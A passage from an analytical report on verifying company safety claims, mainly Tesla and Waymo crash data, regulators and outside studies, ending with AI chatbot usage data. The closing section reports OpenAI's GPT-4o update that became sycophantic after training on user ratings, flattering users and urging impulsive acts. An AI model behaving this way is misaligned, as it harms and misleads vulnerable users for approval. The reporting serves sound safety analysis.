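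### What lawsuits reward

The lawsuit did bring out the data, and the $243 million verdict is a good reason to keep better track of crash files. But the result depended on the police keeping the computers for five years, on the plaintiffs finding someone who could read them, and on the plaintiffs refusing a confidential settlement that they say would have been worth "a lot of money". Thadani and Siddiqui count at least four similar cases that Tesla settled before trial. Settlements compensate people who were hurt, but the public usually learns little from them. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he couldn't repeat the work on a new car. If so, Tesla is now less likely to be caught, even though the verdict has made being caught more expensive.

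Lawsuits can also penalise a company for what it knows. The plaintiffs argued for punitive damages partly because Tesla had reported dozens of similar crashes to NHTSA and so, they said, knew of the danger. Bloom told the jurors to treat earlier crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew, not as proof of a defect. Even so, a cautious company lawyer might conclude that every crash the company records could be used against it later. A rule like this is necessary because ignoring a known danger is worse than missing an unknown one, but it doesn't encourage companies to look for dangers.

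Courts can force companies to hand over records, though slowly and one case at a time. In a separate Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash, a state judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for repeatedly failing to produce documents about vehicle testing. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the documents Tesla finally produced were in a format that made them "virtually useless".

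### Late reports and blacked-out fields

A company may also report crashes late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reports under the Standing General Order, because many described crashes from several months earlier or more. At the time, the order required companies to report a crash within one or five days of receiving notice of it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent in October, lists more than 100 reports that may have been late.

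When NHTSA opened the audit, it noted that Tesla had blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. The October letter partly supports this explanation. Preliminary information pointed to communication problems with modules in the cars, and Tesla had told the agency that some of its data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, so it was reviewing older data. NHTSA asked whether that review was complete and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company had blamed on a drunk driver.

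Even an unintentional fault of this kind misleads anyone relying on Tesla's reports. While it lasted, the federal file showed fewer crashes than had happened, and nobody reading it could tell. NHTSA also asked what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges a crash that its telemetry doesn't confirm. If Tesla treats telemetry as conclusive, it will dismiss genuine reports of crashes that telemetry never captures.

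Tesla also withholds from the public much of what it files. Under the order, companies may mark three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was on a road the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had blacked out that account in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports. Tesla files about 85% of all such reports, nearly 4,000 so far. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their accounts.

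Opposing the Washington Post's lawsuit for the records, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use them to work out how well each version of its hardware and software performed. Tesla may be right, but customers and regulators need that information too. Without the software version, nobody outside the company can check whether an update made FSD worse. And the Post's 2023 article was about whether drivers were using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

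NHTSA receives the full reports, and the redacted public versions still show how many crashes there were, along with the city, month, vehicle and speed. Lambert has been using these details to match reports to fatal crashes that local newspapers covered as ordinary accidents. Matching can identify crashes one at a time, but it can't recover the software version.

### What medicine shows about sponsors

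Four episodes, three of them at one company, can't show how much self-interest biases companies' safety claims in general. Medical researchers have studied the question more systematically, because companies and independent bodies often test the same kinds of drug. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Cochrane network, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.37. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall.

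Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they assigned patients to treatments at random or kept track of them. The sponsored studies were more often properly blinded, meaning people didn't know who was getting which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. A sponsor can also bias a well-run trial by comparing its treatment with a weak one, much as a car company can compare its automated cars with a high human crash rate.

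Some of the difference may be innocent, if companies pay for trials mainly when they already expect the product to work. The figure of 1.27 also measures how often results are favourable, not how exaggerated they are, so it doesn't justify taking 27% off Waymo's reported reduction in crashes. Lundh and colleagues could combine only four papers on side effects, and the result was too uncertain to show a difference either way. The findings on whether a product works are a closer match for crashes than those on side effects, because "fewer crashes than a human driver" is the benefit that companies like Waymo are selling.

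A car company is under at least as much pressure as a drug company, and it has more freedom in how it reports results. Drug companies usually have to register a trial and name its main outcome in advance, and they need a regulator's approval before selling the drug. A car company can publish a crash rate whenever it likes, using a method it chose after seeing the data. Waymo has given up some of this freedom by publishing its benchmark for deaths in advance.

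Researchers can measure selective publication if somebody holds the full set of results. Turner and colleagues did this for antidepressants in 2008, using 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and three were published as unsuccessful. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the agency's figure was 51%.

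### What federal reporting leaves out

NHTSA has nothing like the drug regulator's file, since it collects neither mileage nor the analysis behind a company's published crash rate. NHTSA explained why in a May 2026 notice about renewing the Standing General Order for three years. It described the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way to compare companies. It said that requiring mileage would change the order's purpose and add to the companies' work, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

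Investigators can find defects without mileage data, as they did with Autopilot. But Lambert reports that the monthly number of Tesla crash reports keeps reaching new highs, and without mileage data nobody can tell whether FSD is getting worse or people are just using it more.

Reporting mileage would probably add little work. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319 under the previous version. If about 110 companies each spent two hours a month reporting mileage, which is the time NHTSA allows for one crash report, the total would rise by 2,640 hours, or 14%. Companies that operate driverless cars already know how far their cars have gone. Makers of driver-assistance systems that get little data from customers' cars would find it harder, and might have to submit estimates.

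NHTSA also declined to require independent verification. Companies have to report a crash as soon as someone alleges it, so that investigators learn of it while the evidence is fresh, and verification would delay the report. The agency said it already checks company reports against other sources and doesn't rely on self-reporting alone when it investigates. It thought some of the proposals, such as tamper-proof digital ledgers, went well beyond a crash-reporting rule. These are good reasons not to delay a crash report due within five days. They don't apply to a safety statistic on a company's website, which isn't urgent, but NHTSA considers marketing outside the scope of the notice. In response to criticism of Tesla's redactions, the agency said federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing what companies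 had marked as confidential.

A company has to report only the crashes it has notice of, so one that collects less data may have less to report. Consumer Reports (2026) gives the example of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed that program to send crash data. It learned of one crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called after a month. Consumer Reports wants a company that can monitor its cars to have a duty to find its crashes. NHTSA kept the existing definition of notice.

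Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA on 16 June, three weeks after the notice was due to appear. They cited the faults Reuters had found in Tesla's comparison with human drivers, and argued that a company could comply fully with the order while misleading the public about its safety. In the letter, published by Markey's office, they called this a market failure because people choose cars and rides based on claims they can't check. They wanted companies to report mileage, fleet size, road types, operating conditions, traffic violations, sudden stops and obstruction of emergency vehicles, and to submit the data and methods behind any public safety claim.

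That last demand is the most practical. It would not burden a company that makes no such claims, and it would have let NHTSA see at once that Tesla was comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. Reports of violations and sudden stops would be harder to interpret, because a company that searched its logs thoroughly would report more of them than a careless one. NHTSA had already rejected mandatory reports of near misses as too burdensome.

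The senators also asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data, and set a deadline of 6 July. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter and that Tesla did not respond to requests for comment. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation. If it publishes a draft, the public can comment on what companies must report, and the agency will have to decide again whether that includes mileage.

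## What outsiders have been able to confirm

Waymo is the only driverless operator whose crash rate outsiders can check, because no other operator volunteers its mileage. The most thorough outside check of its record came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years.

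The researchers started with the federal reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other operators filed from 2021 to 2024. These reports don't match police records, because until 2025 companies had to report contacts that few drivers would mention to anyone, such as scraping the underside of the car while entering a parking lot. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, along with cases in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had happened, leaving 736 crashes.

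They then read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, whatever else happened, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. By this standard, 159 of the crashes, or 22%, were reportable. Waymo had 89 of them, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and the other companies 10.

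In 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes, the car was driving without a human supervisor. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is 1.3 crashes per million miles. The human rate works out at about 4 per million, based on 222 billion miles of driving. IIHS and the paper give these comparisons:

| Crashes or area | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
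| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The overall reduction is based on 64 crashes, so the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly 59% to 75%. Waymo had driven little in Austin by the end of 2024, so the result there provides almost no evidence. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, though it may be partly explained by the benchmark, since regional crash rates can be a tough comparison for a taxi service that works mostly in busy districts.

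The method probably favours human drivers in one respect. The researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but only the human crashes that people did report.

The 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS calculated is close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, although the two calculations treat unreported injuries differently. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them, while IIHS leaves that rate alone and discards Waymo's mildest crashes. The agreement makes it less likely that Waymo got its result by choosing a method that favored it.

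IIHS still relied on Waymo for both the crash reports and the mileage behind the crash rate. But to create a 68% advantage where none existed, Waymo would have had to claim three times its real mileage or omit two out of three reportable crashes from its federal filings. Omitting that many crashes would be hard to hide, since most involve another driver who knows what happened. No such check is possible for the 70 reportable crashes at Cruise, Zoox and the other companies.

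### Insurance claims against Waymo

Insurance claims give a count of harm that doesn't start with the company's own reports, because people who want compensation have a reason to file whatever the company's logs show. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, studied claims with Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang recounts in the paper on insurance pricing that Waymo had nine claims for damage to other people's property and two for injuries, which were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same regions. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

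Based on the percentages, human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Allowing for chance in Waymo's small counts, the reduction is between 77% and 95% for property claims and between 71% and 99% for injury claims.

These reductions are larger than the 68% that IIHS found, probably in part because liability claims depend on blame. Someone who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo can't usually claim against it, so liability claims leave out most crashes in which the Waymo is hit. This favours Waymo, because its advantage is much greater in crashes where it hits another vehicle, as the IIHS figures for rear-end crashes show.

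The human benchmark also has a weakness, because Swiss Re matched drivers to Waymo's service areas by postcode, and insurers know more about where a car's owner lives than where the car is driven. Claims from residents of central Phoenix, for example, include crashes on the motorway to Tucson.

This study is not fully independent, though supporters often cite it as independent confirmation. Waymo supplied the mileage and helped write the study. Trent Victor, the company's director of safety research, also co-wrote an earlier paper in the series, which covered 3.8 million miles. Swiss Re has its own reason to be accurate, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But the claims are the independent part, because outsiders decided whether to file them.

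### A comparison that needs no mileage

Researchers can't calculate crash rates for companies that don't publish mileage, but they can compare the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this for automated driving systems (ADS). The paper draws on a total of 2,450 crashes from all operators that file federal reports, and compares the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

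Two differences held up under every definition that Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was less than half as large for automated cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56% as large. But these shares don't show how often the cars crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

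Rear-end crashes allow a stronger inference because each one has a vehicle that hits and a vehicle that gets hit. Human drivers as a group are in each role equally often, so their ratio of hitting to being hit is 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning that they hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. With Waymo excluded, the ratio was 0.14, but so few crashes remained that it could be as high as 0.45.

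A car that brakes abruptly could have a low ratio because it gets hit more often, rather than because it hits others less. The ratio alone can't rule this out, but the IIHS figures show no sign that Waymo's driving attracts collisions from behind. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into others 91% less often than human drivers did, and others ran into them 40% less often. Those rates are 0.09 and 0.60 of the human ones, and dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's. Waymo's mileage cancels out in that division, so the result would hold even if the company had got its mileage wrong.

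Jang also found that the federal data can mislead in several ways. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Anyone who searches for crashes with no driver therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other, and may mistake Waymo's record for the industry's. Tows can also mislead about how serious a crash was, because operators collect a car that can't carry on by itself, however light the damage. A tow truck took away only the automated car after 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle after 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes seemed to have ten times their normal share, but no serious reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

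Empty cars account for some of the apparent safety benefit. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When a driverless car had a passenger on board, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes. Jang concludes that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars.

### Reading the companies' own accounts

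Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading every crash account by hand "unsustainable" as fleets grow. Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the accounts and checked its answers against the boxes that companies tick on the same federal form. The answers on injury severity, tows and airbags matched at least 95% of the time.

The model did much worse at identifying which vehicle had hit the other. According to the recorded points of contact, the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang had instructed it to go by where the vehicles touched and ignore fault, and attributes the result to the model following the framing of the accounts, which the operators write. Some of the 19 disagreements may be errors in the contact data, since a car also has front damage when another vehicle reverses into it. Relying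 on the model would still have lowered the measured share of crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other from 10.7% to 4.1%. Jang used the ticked boxes for the rear-end ratio instead.

The accounts also leave things out. In at least 20 of 112 crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, the written account didn't mention it. In at least 237 of 512 crashes with a named police agency, the account didn't mention the police. A person or program that judges severity from the text alone will therefore miss some serious crashes.

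This could change the IIHS result, but probably not by much. On roughly the same set of crashes, Jang's model classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, while the IIHS researchers classed 21.6% that way. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its advantage would fall from 68% to about 60%.

### The case that robotaxis are still unproven

Six months before the IIHS study, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that it was too early to celebrate the cars' safety. Henry Liu, who leads Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for transport technology, told Zipper that he hadn't seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" of their safety and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data on its website. The IIHS study, which has no Waymo employees among its authors,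 has since answered much of Liu's first complaint. Researchers still lack the raw data, because the published data contain Waymo's descriptions of crashes and not the sensor recordings.

Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, and said "it's not really fair" to compare that with human driving in general. This is a good objection to comparisons with national averages, but a weaker one to comparisons with drivers in the same areas.

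Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants companies to disclose how much their remote staff help the cars. Waymo replied that the German firm TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice. The amount of help matters for predicting future crash rates, though it hardly matters to a passenger whether software or a person in a call centre prevented a crash. If one assistant looks after ten cars today and a hundred next year, today's crash rate may not last.

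The article's weakest argument is about deaths. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes and got a higher death rate than the American average of one per 80 million miles. The same calculation with Waymo's mileage to the end of June 2026 gives a rate below that average, which shows that two deaths are too few to settle the question. Raifman accepted that Waymo hadn't driven far enough for a clear answer, and Koopman has estimated that it would take about 2 billion miles.

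Zipper is on firmer ground in asking about trips instead of miles. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so its cars drive roughly two miles for each mile that they carry someone. Per mile of useful travel, a 68% reduction in crashes then becomes a 36% reduction compared with people who drive themselves, and the 81% reduction in injury crashes becomes 62%. (Human taxis drive empty miles too, so the comparison with them changes less.)

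Zipper warns that robotaxis could also increase the total amount of driving if people find them more pleasant than the alternatives. At the IIHS rate, three robotaxi miles cause about as many crashes as one human-driven mile. If half of the robotaxi miles were driven without passengers, crashes would return to their old level once people travelled about 56% further by car than before. A ride that replaces a bus journey or a walk counts fully towards that increase. A city therefore can't assume that its crashes will fall by 68%, although the extra driving doesn't make the cars themselves less safe.

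Even the sceptics in the article expect the technology to succeed. Liu was "quite confident" that self-driving cars would eventually prove significantly safer. The title also sets a higher standard of certainty than most policy decisions need. With the IIHS study, there is now good outside evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. It is still unclear whether this also holds for deaths, on faster roads or for other companies' cars.

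### Tests that need no fleet data

Liu told Zipper that he wanted designed experiments, in which researchers control the conditions, and his group has built some. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a two-part assessment that testers can run without the company's crash records, its mileage or any knowledge of how the software works.

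The first part resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and reacting to a car that cuts in. To design the cut-in test, the researchers took 11,701 real examples from a public dataset and sorted the possible situations by how hard a driver would have to brake. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failure. Fewer than 1% of the recorded drivers braked as hard as the hardest cases require, so a competent human might fail some of them too.

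The second part puts the software into simulated traffic and estimates a crash rate. Ordinary traffic is so uneventful that this would take an enormous number of simulated miles, so the other cars behave dangerously far more often than real ones do. The researchers then correct for the exaggeration with a method called importance sampling:

*crash rate = average of (crash × p / q)*

Here "crash" is 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability of that run's events in real traffic, and *q* is their probability in the simulator. If a driver cuts in sharply once in 10,000 encounters on the road but once in 10 in the simulator, each crash that results counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average if the simulator has the real probabilities right. As a check, the researchers simulated human traffic at its normal level of danger and got 2.93 crashes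 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the group applied the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed the tests for six of the 14 skills. It hit pedestrians in 79% of the cases where they crossed away from a crosswalk, and in simulated traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The group also found that it stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault after the group reported it.

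This shows that outsiders can measure a system before it has driven a mile in public, which is impossible with fleet records. The results don't apply to Waymo, whose software is far better than Autoware. Outsiders also need access to the system they test. Anyone can download Autoware's code for free, but only Waymo could connect its software to the simulator, and it doesn't sell its cars. Researchers can buy a Tesla, and the group drove one with a 2024 version of FSD on its test track. They had enough money to test only two skills, and the Tesla passed both tests.

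Consumer testers also work with cars that anyone can buy. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* gives results for nine cars. Tesla's Autopilot scored 94% for backing the driver up in an emergency, but only 30% for assistance competence, which includes how well a system keeps the driver involved. The testers also found that Volvo's system didn't lock drivers out after repeated warnings to put their hands on the wheel, a fault that a tester can discover in an afternoon without a crash.

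### What insurers find about driver assistance

Insurers have been much less impressed by driver assistance than by Waymo. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving* quotes Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, who saw "no clear evidence that partial automation is preventing crashes" and warned people not to mistake it for a safety feature. The article suggests that insurers may have a financial motive, because they would rather blame drivers than argue with car makers about software. But IIHS praises automatic braking, and insurers would also save money if driver assistance reduced claims.

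Insurance data avoid the bias from drivers' choice of when to switch the system on, because an insurer counts all of a car's crashes. But this also makes a real benefit harder to see. If a system halves the risk of a crash while it is on, but drivers use it for only a fifth of their miles, total crashes fall by 10%, and other differences between cars with and without the system can easily hide that.

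The absence of clear evidence therefore doesn't contradict Tesla's finding that cars crash about half as often with FSD on, especially since Cicchino was talking about partial automation in general. To test Tesla's claim, an insurer would need to know how much each owner uses FSD, and Tesla has that information.

### The Dutch tests of Tesla's system

In Europe, an authority has to approve a system like FSD before customers can use it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks afterwards. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD (Supervised) for Dutch roads in April 2026 after more than 18 months of work. Its review is the closest any outside body has come to checking Tesla's judgment of the system's safety using Tesla's own data.

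RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy city traffic and extreme weather. The authority also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD with data from recent Teslas without it. It checked how Tesla had collected the data and whether they were complete, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

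Tesla had also sent the RDW a link to its flawed American statistics. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) quotes the RDW's response that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". The RDW didn't say whether it had assessed those figures.

The road data were too few to measure a crash rate. At the rate implied by Tesla's later European figures, hand-driven Teslas would have about one crash in 1.8 million kilometres, so a clean record over that distance would mean little. The approval must therefore rest mainly on the tests and on the system's compliance with more than 400 rules. Those rules were apparently lenient. In November the RDW approved Tesla's request to cap the system's speed at 10% above the limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the previous margin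 was 50%, which allowed 75 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone.

RDW's conclusion has also become more cautious. In April it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By the summer it described the system as "at least as safe". Neither statement compares FSD with ordinary driving.

American evidence calls the driver monitoring into question. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes videos that NBC News found of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, and tricks such as propping a photograph in front of the cabin camera. The RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, so the videos don't refute its finding. But if the versions differ that much, Tesla's billions of American miles are weak evidence that the European version is safe.

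The public can't check the RDW's reasoning, because the assessment has been confidential since 2024 at Tesla's request. The RDW says manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, which limits what it can disclose. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, asked for the evidence within days of the approval, in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). In its later *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC urged governments not to recognise the approval until someone other than the manufacturer had answered its questions in public.

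By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate anyway, without testing the system themselves, Popa reports. Finland approved the system in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). People in these countries now have to rely on the RDW's judgment of the system's safety instead of Tesla's.

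The RDW now requires monthly instead of yearly reports from Tesla. In the summer, the RDW announced that nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Hand-driven Teslas would have had about 12 crashes over that distance at the European rate. The announcement would therefore be good evidence if "relevant" covered the same kinds of crash, but the RDW didn't define the word.

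It is also unclear who will monitor the system in other countries. At a European meeting in July, a Swiss official asked whether the RDW would analyse the monitoring data for countries that adopt its approval. ETSC reports that the answer was that if a situation arose in such a country, the RDW would discuss it with the authorities there. EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). If they vote in favour, the approval will apply throughout the Union.

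## Usage data from chatbots and other AI models

Developers of AI models can argue from scale much as Tesla does. Their usage data include conversations, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and safety flags from a very large number of people. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its tests won't catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems. Nobody outside the company sees as much of that use. But the argument's other premises are harder to satisfy for a chatbot than for a car.

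### What takes the place of a crash

Most people can agree on whether a car has crashed, but a conversation has no equivalent event, so a developer has to write its own definition of a bad response. Even experts then disagree about individual cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers to people in serious distress agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time (coin tosses would agree 50% of the time).

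Harm from a chatbot also tends to happen outside the conversation, so a developer can have a record of every conversation but almost none of the harm. A car's sensors can record a crash, but someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may fall ill a week later, and the log will show only a conversation that seemed to go well.

Chatbot usage data also lacks a human benchmark. Without the chatbot, a person might have asked a doctor, a friend, a search engine or nobody, and no public record shows what would have happened in each case. Developers mostly compare a model with its predecessor, which can show that the new model is better but not that either one is safe.

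Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer receives no logs from those copies, so it lacks large-scale data on how they are used. It can't tell how many conversations take place or whether somebody has removed the safeguards. If people who want to misuse a model prefer a copy that nobody monitors, the logs from the developer's own service will also make misuse look rarer than it is.

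### The update that users liked

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run it on fixed sets of questions to check for dangerous answers, mostly the kind that a malicious user would seek. Experienced staff had also chatted with it to get a feel for its behaviour. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. The fixed tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests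 required before a release measured it.

OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, despite the testers' unease. It later called this "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped. Suppose that 55% of users prefer a more agreeable version, but that in one conversation in 10,000 it encourages a user to act on a delusion, and that user likes the answer too. A test with 1,000 users would put the preference between 52% and 58%, and a test with a million would put it between 54.9% and 55.1%. Both tests would count any harmed users as satisfied.

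The ratings were also part of the cause, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the signals that OpenAI trained the model on, and people sometimes favour agreeable answers. A model trained to earn approval will probably score well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI believes that adding this feedback and making several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Waymo's school-bus fault similarly arose because a new feature interacted with an old one.

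The testers were right, but one success doesn't show how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account doesn't say how testers felt about the others. If they had felt uneasy about most of them, their unease about this one would have meant little. Testers' impressions are also useful only for common faults. In an hour of chatting, a tester will see flattery but almost certainly not a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

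Usage data did help after the release. Early use and feedback made the problem clear to OpenAI by Sunday, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. OpenAI found the problem much faster than Waymo found the school-bus fault, but by then the update had reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users. The company has since promised to block releases based on testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good.

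User ratings can miss improvements as well as faults. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers produced with and without the summaries.

### Counting people in distress

Developers use classifiers, programs that flag conversations matching a definition, to count harms that users don't report. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT.

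| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for messages is broader than the figure for users because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages, so it matters whether one counts users or messages. None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since a service with so many users will include many people who were already ill.

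OpenAI warned that rare conditions are hard to count and compared the task to medical screening, where even an accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It didn't publish its classifier's error rates or say whether it had corrected the estimates for them.

Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). Among a million users:

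- 700 show the signs, and the classifier flags 630 of them.
- 999,300 don't, and it flags 999 of them.
- It flags 1,629 people altogether, and 61% of those flags are wrong.

A company that simply counted the flags would report 0.16%, more than twice the true figure, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of users. If it knows both error rates, it can correct the count:

*true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)*

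*(0.163% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.07%*

The correction works only if the company knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the rate were 0.05%, the same flags would imply that 0.126% of users show the signs, and if it were 0.15%, only 0.014% would. An error of 0.05 percentage points in either direction therefore produces a ninefold range of estimates. Adding more users doesn't narrow that range. With 100 million users, the margin of error from chance would be about half a per cent of the estimate, so the uncorrected 0.16% would look extremely precise.

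The false flags also make changes harder to detect. If the true share halved to 0.035%, the flagged share would fall by only about a fifth, from 0.163% to 0.131%.

Clinicians could fix part of this by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they confirmed 39% of them, the company would know that 0.063% of users were flagged and in distress. The cases the classifier missed are much harder to count. In the example, there are 70 among nearly a million unflagged users, so a clinician would have to read about 14,000 users' conversations to find one.

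OpenAI also used three methods to measure whether an update to GPT-5 had improved the model's answers to people in distress. For the automated tests, the reductions below are calculated from the scores OpenAI published.

| Topic | Fall in undesired answers, real traffic | Automated tests | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
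| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

All nine figures show an improvement, which is good evidence that the model improved, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. The clinicians found the smallest reduction on every topic, but they compared the update with GPT-4o, while the figures in the other two columns are relative to an earlier GPT-5. The automated tests and the clinicians' ratings also used deliberately difficult conversations, so their results can't be applied directly to everyday use. OpenAI wrote the definitions of a good answer that it used both to train the model and to grade it, though it reviewed them with outside clinicians.

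### Looking for patterns without a definition

A classifier finds only what somebody has defined, so it wouldn't have flagged sycophancy before anyone decided to measure it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a system that groups conversations without anyone specifying beforehand what to look for. *Clio* (2024) describes how the system finds patterns across millions of conversations without staff having to read them, and compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched.

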